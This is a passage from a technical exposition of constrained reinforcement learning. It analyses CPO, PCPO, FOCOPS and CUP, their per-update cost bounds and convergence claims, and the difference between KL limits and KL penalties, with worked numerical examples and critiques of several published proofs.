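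Training a network to imitate $q$ minimises a different average of the same logarithm from the one in the proof. The imitation loss, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\text{new}})$, weights each action by how often $q$ takes it, whereas the proof weights it by how often the safe policy does. In the first update of the running example, the exact solution moves from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.845$. If the network learns nothing and stays at 0.9, the imitation loss is only 0.015, because $q$ rarely takes the cautious action and the mismatch there gets little weight. The error that matters for the proof is 0.44, as large as all the progress the exact update would have made. A low imitation loss is therefore weak evidence that the contraction still holds, particularly early in training, when safe actions are rare.

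Some copying errors occur because the network can represent only a limited range of policies, and more training will not remove them. In *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023), the network learns by regression to match a target that combines the action values with a term for the previous policy, which in the KL case is the logarithm of its probabilities. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) points out that this creates two sources of error, since the network generally cannot represent either part exactly. The equivalence between mirror descent and the natural policy gradient is also less certain here. According to *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026), the natural policy gradient update may need to be modified to stay within a restricted class, and its form may depend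 on the restriction.

The two-state example from the previous section, in which a system incurs a cost of 1 only if it continues twice, shows how serious this can be. One of its safe policies continues with probability 10/11 in the first state and 1/11 in the second. If the network cannot distinguish the two states, it has to use the same probability in both. The best imitation then continues with probability 0.52, when each state is weighted by how often the safe policy visits it. Its expected cost is 0.27, nearly three times the limit of 0.1.

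A KL limit on the copying step, which CVPO calls the M-step, reduces the damage from any one bad copy. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit, the policy could no longer satisfy the constraint on one of the button tasks and earned less reward on two others. They attribute this to overfitting, because without the limit the network can collapse onto the actions that looked best in the current batch.

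## Constrained Policy Optimization: a bound on each update without convergence

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep the cost within its limit at every update rather than reduce it gradually over many. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and predicted to be safe. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one such update can exceed the cost limit. They did not prove that the sequence of policies converges, and their bound does not imply it.

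### The update, step by step

The ideal update would maximise $J_r(\pi)$ over the safe policies within a KL limit of the current policy $\pi_k$. That requires the cost of policies that nobody has run, so CPO replaces reward and cost with surrogates, predictions that use the new policy's action probabilities but the old policy's state visits. Write $q^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted number of visits to state $s$ under $\pi$. The update solves

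$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{s,a}q^{\pi_k}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k)+\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi_k}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\le d,\qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s q^{\pi_k}(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\delta.$$

The last condition limits the average KL divergence over the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits. All the sums are weighted by those visits, so one batch of runs with $\pi_k$ is enough to estimate them.

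For a neural network with thousands of parameters $\theta$, this problem is still too expensive to solve directly. When $\delta$ is small, though, the surrogates are nearly linear in the parameter change $x=\theta-\theta_k$. The KL divergence is nearly quadratic, because both its value and its gradient are zero at $x=0$. CPO therefore solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad v+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx\le\delta,$$

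where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $v=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. If the KL limit binds, the solution has the form

$$x=\frac1\kappa\,H^{-1}(g-\lambda b),$$

which is a natural gradient step on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, with $\kappa$ setting its length. The multiplier $\lambda$ plays the same role as in a primal-dual method, but CPO calculates it from scratch at every update, whereas a primal-dual method stores it and adjusts it gradually. With a single constraint, both numbers have a closed form. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so the algorithm finds $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with vectors.

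The proposed step may violate the original constraints because of these approximations. A backtracking line search therefore shortens it until the estimates of the cost surrogate and the KL divergence are both within their limits.

Sometimes there is no safe policy to find. In the approximate problem, the smallest divergence at which the predicted cost meets the limit is $v^2/(2b^{\top}H^{-1}b)$. If the current policy is unsafe and this number exceeds $\delta$, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the KL limit allows:

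$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

A line search follows this step too. (PCPO, a later variant, projects each update onto the constraint instead.)

In the one-state problem with cost limit 0.3, if the parameter is the log-odds of the risky action, $g$, $b$ and $H$ all equal $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ with a divergence limit of $\delta=0.01$, the nearest safe policy is at a divergence of 2.0 under the quadratic approximation. This is far above the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step. The formula lowers the log-odds by 0.47, which reduces $p$ to 0.849. The true divergence of that step is 0.0128, slightly over the limit, so the line search would shorten it. Without the line search, nine such steps reduce $p$ to 0.31, and a safe policy is then within the divergence limit. Each step is a KL-regularised update against cost, with the step size chosen to reach the KL limit. The contraction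 argument from the previous section therefore applies to the recovery phase when costs are exact and there is one state.

### The worst-case bound

When the update does find a solution, Achiam and colleagues guarantee that

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \varepsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\sum_a\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\Big|.$$

The proof starts from the performance difference identity, from which the surrogate differs only in using the old policy's state visits. Since the average advantage in any state is at most $\varepsilon_C$ in size, the error is at most

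$$\varepsilon_C\sum_s\big|q^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)-q^{\pi_k}(s)\big|.$$

The next step bounds the difference in visits by the difference in behaviour. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the average of this distance over the states that the old policy visits, then

$$\sum_s\big|q^{\pi_{k+1}}(s)-q^{\pi_k}(s)\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

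One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the policies can choose different actions at any step of a run. The other appears because one different choice may change which states the run visits from then on.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying the factors gives an error of at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, and since the update keeps the surrogate at or below $d$, the bound follows. Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of the KL divergence because the total variation distance is symmetric, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out for a related bound on reward.

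For typical settings, the bound is very weak. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, the permitted excess is $0.1414\times0.99\times0.1/0.0001$, or about 140, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when each step costs between 0 and 1. This excess is proportional to the square root of $\delta$, so reducing it from 140 to 1 would require a KL limit almost 20,000 times smaller.

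The actual error can be tiny. In the earlier example, a system incurs a cost of 1 only if it continues twice. If it continues with probability 0.3 in each state, its expected cost is 0.09, which is under a limit of 0.1. An update that raises both probabilities to 0.3167 has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a true cost of 0.1003, because the surrogate omits only the product of the two changes. Here $\varepsilon_C$ is about 0.017, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ the formula would allow an excess of 23. Much of the gap arises because the formula allows for errors over about a hundred steps, while this example ends after two.

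### What happened in the first experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. The experiments used $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.995$. With these values and $\varepsilon_C=0.1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 563. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10, and in the simpler tasks CPO followed them almost exactly.

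A primal-dual method with the same KL limit also usually ended up safe, but it violated the constraint during training. On the ant's circle task, it stayed roughly within the safety limit until the ant learned to run, around update 350, when the cost began rising faster than the multiplier could. Fixed penalties were hard to tune. On the same task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the ant never earned any reward.

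In most of these tasks, Achiam and colleagues had CPO constrain a stricter cost than the one they wanted to limit. They added to each step's cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This safety margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the constraint without it.

These results do not establish that the constrained update was responsible for CPO's performance. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) tested a simple baseline that, within a KL limit, maximises only the reward while the latest policy is safe and minimises only the cost while it is unsafe. This baseline was competitive with CPO on reward and constraint satisfaction, which suggests that CPO's recovery rule alone could account for its performance. The worst-case bound does not apply to recovery steps, because it assumes that the update found a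 policy with a safe predicted cost. On recent tasks with a cost limit of zero, Wagner and colleagues infer from the direction of CPO's updates that it spends considerable time in recovery.

### Why the bound does not add up to convergence

The bound measures the excess over the cost limit rather than over the previous policy's cost, so violations do not accumulate from one update to the next. They need not shrink, however, because with a fixed $\delta$ and a similar $\varepsilon_C$, the thousandth update may overshoot by as much as the first.

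The corresponding guarantee for reward is worse in this respect because it limits only the change from one policy to the next. If the current policy is safe, an update can lower the reward by at most the same expression, with the reward advantage in place of the cost advantage. Over a hundred updates, the permitted losses add up to a hundred times that amount.

The contraction proof in the previous section tracked the divergence from a fixed safe policy, whereas the KL limit only controls the distance between consecutive policies. A policy can therefore alternate between a step of size $\delta$ in one direction and a step back indefinitely without violating the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) lists oscillation around the constraint among the common failure modes of ordinary trust regions.

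Shrinking the KL limit over time makes the permitted excess vanish if $\varepsilon_C$ stays bounded, but the policy may stop moving before it becomes safe. Suppose the one-state policy starts at $p=0.9$ and takes recovery steps with a KL limit of $0.01/k^4$ at update $k$. The length of a step is proportional to the square root of the limit, so the lengths fall as $1/k^2$ and have a finite sum. The policy stalls at about $p=0.8$ and never becomes safe. With a limit of $0.01/k^2$, it becomes safe, but only after several thousand updates.

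An algorithm with a KL limit can still converge when it has exact information. In *Mirror Learning*, Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) studied a broad class of updates without a cost constraint, including trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the KL-limited algorithm on which CPO builds. They proved that with exact advantages the expected reward never falls and converges to the optimum. The proof gives no convergence rate because it works by showing that a policy at which these updates stop making progress must already be optimal.

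For a cost limit of zero, Wagner and colleagues' convergence theorem also covers an idealised CPO that includes the recovery step and has access to the true cost of every policy. This is their case $\beta=1$, for which the theorem guarantees that the cost converges but not that the reward does. Both theorems assume that the algorithm is given the direction of improvement, which in practice it has to estimate from a batch of noisy runs.

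### Limiting KL divergence and penalising it

Many practical algorithms replace the KL penalty in the theory with a KL limit because a limit is easier to tune, and people often treat the two as interchangeable. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) examines how noise affects both kinds of update and shows that they behave very differently on the two-armed bandit, one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning.

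The learner repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, with average rewards $\Delta/2$ and $-\Delta/2$. Each observed reward includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner follows its current policy for $\tau$ pulls, estimates the gap between the arms from those pulls alone, and updates the policy. Lazić and colleagues ran 100 phases of 20 pulls with $\sigma=1$, using gaps of 0.5 and 1 and values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the KL parameter $\eta$.

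With only two arms, the KL-limited update moves towards whichever arm the estimate favours until it reaches the limit, however small the estimated gap. The KL-regularised update adds $\eta$ times the estimated gap to the log-odds of the better arm, so the log-odds are proportional to the sum of all the estimates so far. Errors in that sum tend to cancel, while the true gap accumulates.

Suppose the policy chooses the better arm with probability 0.99, and an unlucky phase gives an estimated gap of −0.3. With $\eta=0.5$, the regularised update lowers the probability to 0.988, while the limited update, with $\eta$ as its limit, lowers it to about 0.58.

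Such phases never stop occurring. The estimate is most reliable when the learner splits its pulls evenly, and even then it has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{\tau}\Delta/(2\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a gap of 0.5 this is about 13%. After a wrong estimate, the limited update chooses the better arm with probability at most $e^{-\eta}$, even if it chose that arm every time before. From this, Lazić and colleagues derived a lower bound on the expected regret, the total reward lost over $T$ pulls compared with always choosing the better arm:

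$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{\sqrt{\tau}\,\Delta}{2\sigma}\Big)\big(1-e^{-\eta}\big)(T-\tau).$$

For $\Delta=0.5$, $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.5$, $\tau=20$ and $T=2000$, the right-hand side is about 25.7, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 51 times. With a gap of 1 it falls to about 4.9, because wrong estimates are rarer. These losses are small but grow in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per pull never goes to zero. Earlier work gives an upper bound on the regularised update's regret that grows as $T^{3/4}$, so the update's average loss goes to zero. In the example runs, the regularised update converged to the better arm for both gaps. The limited update found the better arm quickly but then kept switching away, even with the larger gap.

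In larger experiments, the contrast was less clear. On a simulated pole-balancing task with simple policies, the limited version oscillated more than the regularised ones, but it tended to do better with a neural network. On two harder control tasks, it found good policies but tended to converge more slowly and oscillate more near the optimum. Lazić and colleagues think the success of KL-limited methods comes at least partly from good advantage estimates, and perhaps also from keeping the best policy seen during training.

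Errors also average out under a KL penalty in settings beyond bandits. Earlier work had shown this for value iteration, which refines its value estimates by only one step between policy updates. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to policy iteration, which evaluates each new policy in full. Its policy update includes an entropy bonus as well as a KL penalty, so older estimates count for less. The resulting error is a weighted average of all past evaluation errors, in which each error's weight is multiplied by $\beta$ at every later update. If the errors are independent and equally large, $\beta=0.9$ reduces their standard deviation to about 23% of a single error's, but a constant error remains almost unchanged. A stronger KL penalty brings $\beta$ closer to 1, which averages over more updates but slows convergence.

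### What carries over to a cost limit

The bandit has no safety constraint. Lazić and colleagues abbreviate their KL-limited method as "CPO", but it only maximises reward and is not the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. It also measures the divergence of the old policy from the new one, whereas CPO measures the divergence of the new policy from the old one. On the same bandit, an exact update using CPO's direction of divergence would behave differently. Once the policy was close enough to always choosing one arm, the update would jump to that choice and could never leave it, because any other policy would be at infinite divergence. The policy would therefore settle, but it might settle on the worse arm with some probability, so the expected regret would still grow linearly.

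CPO does have the underlying problem that each update reacts fully to its latest batch. In the one-state problem with limit 0.3, suppose the algorithm knows the advantages exactly but estimates the current policy's cost from 100 runs. Near the limit, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.046. Reward always increases with $p$, so each update moves $p$ to where the predicted cost is exactly 0.3, unless the KL limit stops it first. If the estimate was 0.04 too low, the new policy has $p=0.34$. Each batch has a new error, so $p$ keeps scattering around 0.3 with a spread of roughly 0.046, and about half of the policies are unsafe, however long training lasts. Halving the spread takes four times as many runs per update. Training against a stricter limit shifts the whole distribution of $p$ down, but it also reduces reward.

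A KL penalty would smooth out such errors if they were independent from batch to batch. But if a learned model consistently underestimates the cost, averaging its estimates gives the same underestimate. A penalty also does not solve the problem of finding the right multiplier.

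## Projecting each update back onto the constraint: PCPO and CUP

CPO tries to improve the reward and satisfy the constraint in a single step, which is impossible when no safe policy lies within its KL limit. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) split the step in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first improves the reward, ignoring the constraint, then moves the result to the nearest policy with a safe predicted cost. They used the geometric properties of projection onto a convex set to derive a bound for each update and a theorem about where the updates stop.

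### The two steps

The reward step is an ordinary TRPO update, which maximises the reward surrogate within a KL limit $\delta$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ and produces an intermediate policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$. The projection step then finds the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that minimises the distance $D(\pi_{k+1},\pi_{k+1/2})$ while meeting CPO's constraint on the predicted cost. The distance $D$ is either the average KL divergence or the squared Euclidean distance between the parameter vectors (the $L^2$ distance).

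For a neural network, PCPO makes the same approximations as CPO. Write $g$ and $b$ again for the reward and cost gradients, $v$ for the excess over the limit, $x$ for the parameter change and $H$ for the matrix that measures KL divergence, also known as the Fisher information matrix. The reward step is $x_{1/2}=\eta H^{-1}g$ with $\eta=\sqrt{2\delta/(g^{\top}H^{-1}g)}$. The projection minimises $\tfrac12(x-x_{1/2})^{\top}M(x-x_{1/2})$ subject to $v+b^{\top}x\le0$, where $M=H$ for KL projection and $M$ is the identity for $L^2$ projection. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $x=x_{1/2}-\mu M^{-1}b$, and the constraint determines $\mu$. The whole update is therefore

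$$x=\eta H^{-1}g-\mu M^{-1}b,\qquad \mu=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\eta\,b^{\top}H^{-1}g+v}{b^{\top}M^{-1}b}\Big).$$

With KL projection, PCPO's step combines the same two directions as CPO's, but the lengths differ. Suppose the policy is exactly at the cost limit and the reward gradient points towards higher cost. Both algorithms then move along the constraint in the same direction. CPO moves as far as the KL limit allows, whereas PCPO moves only by the part of the reward step that remains after projection. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the reward and cost gradients, measured with $H^{-1}$, CPO's predicted gain is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times that of the unconstrained step and PCPO's is $1-c^2$ times. For $c=0.9$, these are 44% and 19%.

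From an unsafe policy, PCPO can move much further than CPO, because the KL limit applies only to the reward step. In the one-state problem with limit 0.3, a policy at $p=0.9$ has $v=0.6$ and $b=H=0.09$. The update lowers the log-odds by $0.6/0.09$, about 6.7, which takes $p$ to 0.011. This makes the policy safe after one update, while CPO's recovery steps with $\delta=0.01$ needed about ten. But the policy has lost almost all its reward and takes six more updates to climb back to the limit. It overshoots because PCPO approximates the constraint as linear in the parameters; an exact projection would have stopped at $p=0.3$.

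### Two facts about projection

Let $C$ be a closed convex set, $y$ the point of $C$ nearest to $x$, and $z$ any other point of $C$. Write $\langle u,w\rangle=u^{\top}Mw$ for the inner product and $\|u\|$ for the corresponding length. The segment from $y$ to $z$ lies in $C$, so no point on it is nearer to $x$ than $y$ is:

$$\|x-y\|^2\le\|x-y-\alpha(z-y)\|^2=\|x-y\|^2-2\alpha\langle x-y,\,z-y\rangle+\alpha^2\|z-y\|^2.$$

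Dividing by $\alpha$ and letting it shrink to zero gives $\langle x-y,\,z-y\rangle\le0$, so the angle at $y$ between the directions to $x$ and $z$ is at least a right angle.

It follows that projection never increases the distance between two points, a property called non-expansiveness. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the projections of $x_1$ and $x_2$, adding the inequality for each of them gives

$$\|y_1-y_2\|^2\le\langle x_1-x_2,\,y_1-y_2\rangle\le\|x_1-x_2\|\,\|y_1-y_2\|.$$

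Projection leaves a safe policy unchanged. So if the current parameters are in $C$, the reward step and projection together move them no further than the reward step alone.

KL divergence is not a squared length, but it obeys an analogous rule, the Pythagorean inequality. Let $y$ minimise $\mathrm{KL}(y\|x)$ over a convex set of distributions. Moving from $y$ towards another member $z$ cannot reduce the divergence, so its derivative in that direction is non-negative:

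$$\sum_a\big(z(a)-y(a)\big)\log\frac{y(a)}{x(a)}\ge0.$$

The part of this sum with $z(a)$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(z\|x)-\mathrm{KL}(z\|y)$, and the part with $y(a)$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(y\|x)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(z\|x)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(z\|y)+\mathrm{KL}(y\|x).$$

In one example, the current policy is $p=0.2$, the reward step moves it to 0.45, and the projection brings it back to 0.3. The divergence of 0.2 from 0.45 is 0.138. The divergences of 0.2 from 0.3 (0.026) and of 0.3 from 0.45 (0.047) add up to 0.073, which is well below 0.138, so the inequality holds. The projection has also brought the policy closer to where it started.

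### Bounds for a single update

For an update from a safe policy, Yang and colleagues obtain CPO's bounds on cost and reward with the same constants. Their proof applies the Pythagorean inequality with $\pi_k$ as $z$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2}).$$

But the reward step limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi_k)$, the divergence in the other direction. The proof relies on the two divergences being nearly equal for small steps.

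After a large reward step, KL projection can move the policy further from the old one. Suppose the old policy takes a risky action with probability 0.3 and each of two cautious actions with probability 0.35. A reward step changes these probabilities to 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.39 from the old policy. KL projection returns the risky action to 0.3 and keeps the ratio between the cautious ones, giving them probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.01, which raises the divergence to 0.43. With a KL limit of 0.01, a similar example can exceed the limit by only about 0.2%, so this hardly matters in practice. The proof could also easily avoid the approximation if the reward step limited $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)$ instead, because Pinsker's inequality holds in either direction.

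For an unsafe starting policy, the theorem replaces $\delta$ in both bounds with

$$\delta+\frac{v^2}{2\,b^{\top}H^{-1}b}.$$

The extra term approximates the divergence needed to remove the current violation. At $p=0.9$ with $\delta=0.01$, the total is 2.01, but the update to $p=0.011$ has a true divergence of 2.22, so the approximation is already slightly too low.

The reward bound in this theorem is wrong as stated. The proof drops the predicted change in reward as non-negative, which is correct when the update starts from a safe policy but not when it starts from an unsafe one. In a problem with a single decision, we can set $\gamma=0$, and the bound then implies that the reward cannot fall. But an exact projection from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.3$ lowers it by 0.6. The cost bound does not have this problem, because the projection enforces the constraint on predicted cost wherever the update starts.

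### Where the updates stop

The convergence theorem concerns an idealised version of PCPO with exact gradients. It assumes that the constraint set $C$ is a fixed, closed, convex set of parameters, that $H$ is invertible, and that the reward $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of parameter change. For KL projection, applying the angle inequality with the current parameters as $z$ gives $g^{\top}x\ge x^{\top}Hx/\eta$. Smoothness then implies

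$$J(\theta_{k+1})\ \ge\ J(\theta_k)+x^{\top}\Big(\frac1\eta H-\frac{\ell}{2}I\Big)x.$$

The reward therefore rises at every update that changes the parameters, provided the smallest singular value of $H$ is greater than $\eta\ell/2$. This value measures how much the policy changes in the parameter direction that affects it least. If it is small, a step with a small KL divergence can still change the parameters by a large amount, and the linear prediction of the reward may then be inaccurate.

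Updates stop when $x=0$, which for KL projection means that $g=\alpha b$ for some $\alpha\ge0$. This is the usual first-order condition for a constrained optimum, with $\alpha$ as the multiplier. The theorem is less useful when the optimum lies strictly inside the constraint set. The reward step always uses the whole KL limit, however small the gradient, so with a fixed $\delta$ the policy keeps stepping past such an optimum. In the inequality, $\eta$ grows without bound as $g$ goes to zero, and the condition on $H$ eventually fails.

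With $L^2$ projection, the stopping condition is $H^{-1}g=\alpha b$, which differs from the usual one. Suppose the policy is exactly on the limit, $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, $b=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,0.01)$. The reward step is proportional to $(1,1)$, and the projection cancels it completely. But moving in the direction $(1,-1)$ would raise the reward without changing the predicted cost, so the algorithm stops at a point that is not a local optimum.

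The theorem's claim that $L^2$ projection improves the reward if the largest singular value of $H$ is at most 1 and $\eta<2/\ell$ is also false. Changing the reward gradient to $g=(1,0.1)$ makes the reward step $\eta(1,10)$. The $L^2$ projection turns this step into $\eta(-4.5,4.5)$, which lowers the predicted reward by $4.05\eta$, whereas KL projection gives about $\eta(0.89,-0.89)$ and raises it by $0.80\eta$. The proof compares $g^{\top}x$ with $g^{\top}H^{-1}x$ as if each direction contributed with the same sign. Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, as a guide to choosing between the projections. Their derivation treats the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ as equal to the smallest singular value of $H$, when it is the reciprocal of that value, so the guide is unproven.

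### Which assumptions survive a neural network

Smoothness is the most plausible of the three assumptions. Yang and colleagues used networks with tanh activations, which are smooth, unlike networks with kinked activations such as ReLU. However, nobody knows $\ell$ for a trained network, so nobody can check the condition on $H$.

The set of safe parameters is "non-convex in general" (*Embedding Safety into RL*). The first section gave an example for softmax parameters, where the midpoint of two safe policies is unsafe. PCPO linearises the constraint to get a convex set, but the resulting half-space changes at every update, and the theorem needs one fixed set. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) avoids the linearised cost by using samples to approximate a safe region of network weights. It defines safety using a backup controller and safety metrics.

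The Fisher matrix $H$ is also often singular. Even in a tabular softmax policy, adding the same number to every parameter in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so $H$ has a zero singular value. In large networks, many combinations of weights have little effect on the policy. PCPO uses the conjugate gradient method instead of inverting $H$ directly, but this method becomes inaccurate when the singular values differ widely.

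If all the assumptions held and KL projection stopped at a point that meets the first-order condition, that point would be the best safe policy, given exact gradients and a tabular policy that visits every state and gives every action positive probability. This follows because the problem is linear in occupancy measures. It need not hold for a network with fewer degrees of freedom. For example, the stop-or-continue system from the first section could have a reward of 1 for stopping at once, a reward of 3 for continuing twice, and a cost limit of 0.5. If the network cannot distinguish the two states, it continues with the same probability $p$ in both. Ignoring discounting, its expected reward is $1-p+3p^2$ and its expected cost is $p^2$. From $p=0.1$ the reward rises as $p$ falls, so the updates lead towards $p=0$ and a reward of 1, although a safe policy with $p$ near 0.71 would have an expected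 reward of 1.79.

A point can even satisfy the first-order condition while having a lower objective value than its neighbours along the edge of the constraint set. Yang and colleagues compare the two projections by maximising $5x_1^2-x_2^2$ subject to $x_1+x_2\le-1$, where the objective is unbounded above. From the same starting point, $L^2$ projection diverges to infinity, while KL projection gets stuck. On the edge of the constraint set, the first-order condition holds only at $(0.25,-1.25)$, which has the lowest objective value on that edge.

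### FOCOPS and CUP

PCPO needs second-order information in both steps, which *CAPSULE* (2026) lists as its main computational drawback. Two later algorithms use only first derivatives. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) introduced one of them, first-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. FOCOPS starts from the same problem as CPO but solves it over all policies instead of over network parameters. When the current policy is safe, the solution $\pi^*$ given in *CSPO* has the same closed form as CVPO's E-step. FOCOPS then "projects" $\pi^*$ onto the policies that the network can represent. This projection is the copying step discussed earlier, not a return to the safe set. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate bound on the worst violation during training. *CAPSULE* describes the method as simple and often sample-efficient,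 but prone to instability.

Constrained update projection (CUP) keeps PCPO's order, with the reward first and the constraint second. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. They changed the surrogates to use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard way to reduce noise in advantage estimates. For the cost, it computes

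$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\omega)^l\big(c_{t+l}+\gamma V_c(s_{t+l+1})-V_c(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where a smaller $\omega$ gives less noise but relies more on the learned value function $V_c$. They also replaced the hard KL limit with penalties. The reward step maximises the new reward surrogate minus $\alpha_k\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)}$, averaged over states inside the root. The projection then finds the policy closest to the result that satisfies

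$$J_c(\pi_k)+\Delta_c(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)}\ \le\ d,$$

where $\Delta_c(\pi)$ is the predicted change in cost. The last term on the left is a safety margin that grows with the size of the update.

Yang, Ji and colleagues prove that the true cost exceeds $J_c(\pi_k)+\Delta_c(\pi)$ by at most $K\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)}$, for a coefficient $K$ that reduces to CPO's when $\omega=0$. Combining this with the projection's constraint gives

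$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+(K-\beta_k)\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})}.$$

A larger $\beta_k$ therefore makes the guarantee stronger, as one would expect of a safety margin. Their theorem instead gives an excess proportional to $\beta_k$, from which they conclude that the policy becomes safe as $\beta_k$ goes to zero. They insert this factor in the proof without deriving it. With $\beta_k=0$, the corrected bound vanishes only if the updates shrink to zero. For $\omega>0$, $K$ also grows with the number of states, so the bound is uninformative for robots with continuous states.

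The proof also switches the direction of the KL divergence, on the grounds that the two directions are nearly equal in a small enough neighbourhood. This is unnecessary for the projection in the theory, which minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})$. The proof starts from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1/2})$, and the Pythagorean inequality uses that quantity to bound $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1})$, which is already in the direction the cost bound needs. The published implementation, however, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\|\pi)$. The Pythagorean inequality above does not cover that projection, so the argument for the implementation depends on small steps.

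Even in the exact version, the constraint set can be non-convex because the square root can create gaps in it. In the one-state problem with a limit of 0.9, a current policy of $p=0.9$ and $\beta_k=0.45$, the policies $p=0.9$ and $p=0.85$ satisfy CUP's constraint but $p=0.89$ does not.

In practice CUP approximates the projection with primal-dual gradient steps. This avoids inverting $H$, but the policies may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adjusting.

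### The experimental record

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on the circle and gathering tasks from the CPO experiments and on two traffic simulations. In one simulation, the algorithm controlled traffic lights and had to avoid keeping any light red for more than seven seconds. In the other, it controlled self-driving cars at a bottleneck and had to avoid holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds. Across these tasks, the researchers reported 3.5 times fewer constraint violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. For the same reward, PCPO had 66 times fewer violations than CPO when a point robot ran in a circle, and 15 times fewer on the gathering task.

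The set-up probably favoured PCPO. All the algorithms used $\delta=10^{-4}$, a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO experiments. This makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter but does not limit PCPO's projection in this way. The comparison also left out the learned safety margin that had helped CPO. Each result came from only five runs.

On the traffic-light task, PCPO with KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores the constraint. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues traced this to a badly conditioned Fisher matrix. Ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method gave an inaccurate direction for reducing the cost, and twenty worked better. Because of the same conditioning problem, $L^2$ projection satisfied the constraint better than KL projection in most of the high-dimensional tasks, although its reward fluctuated more.

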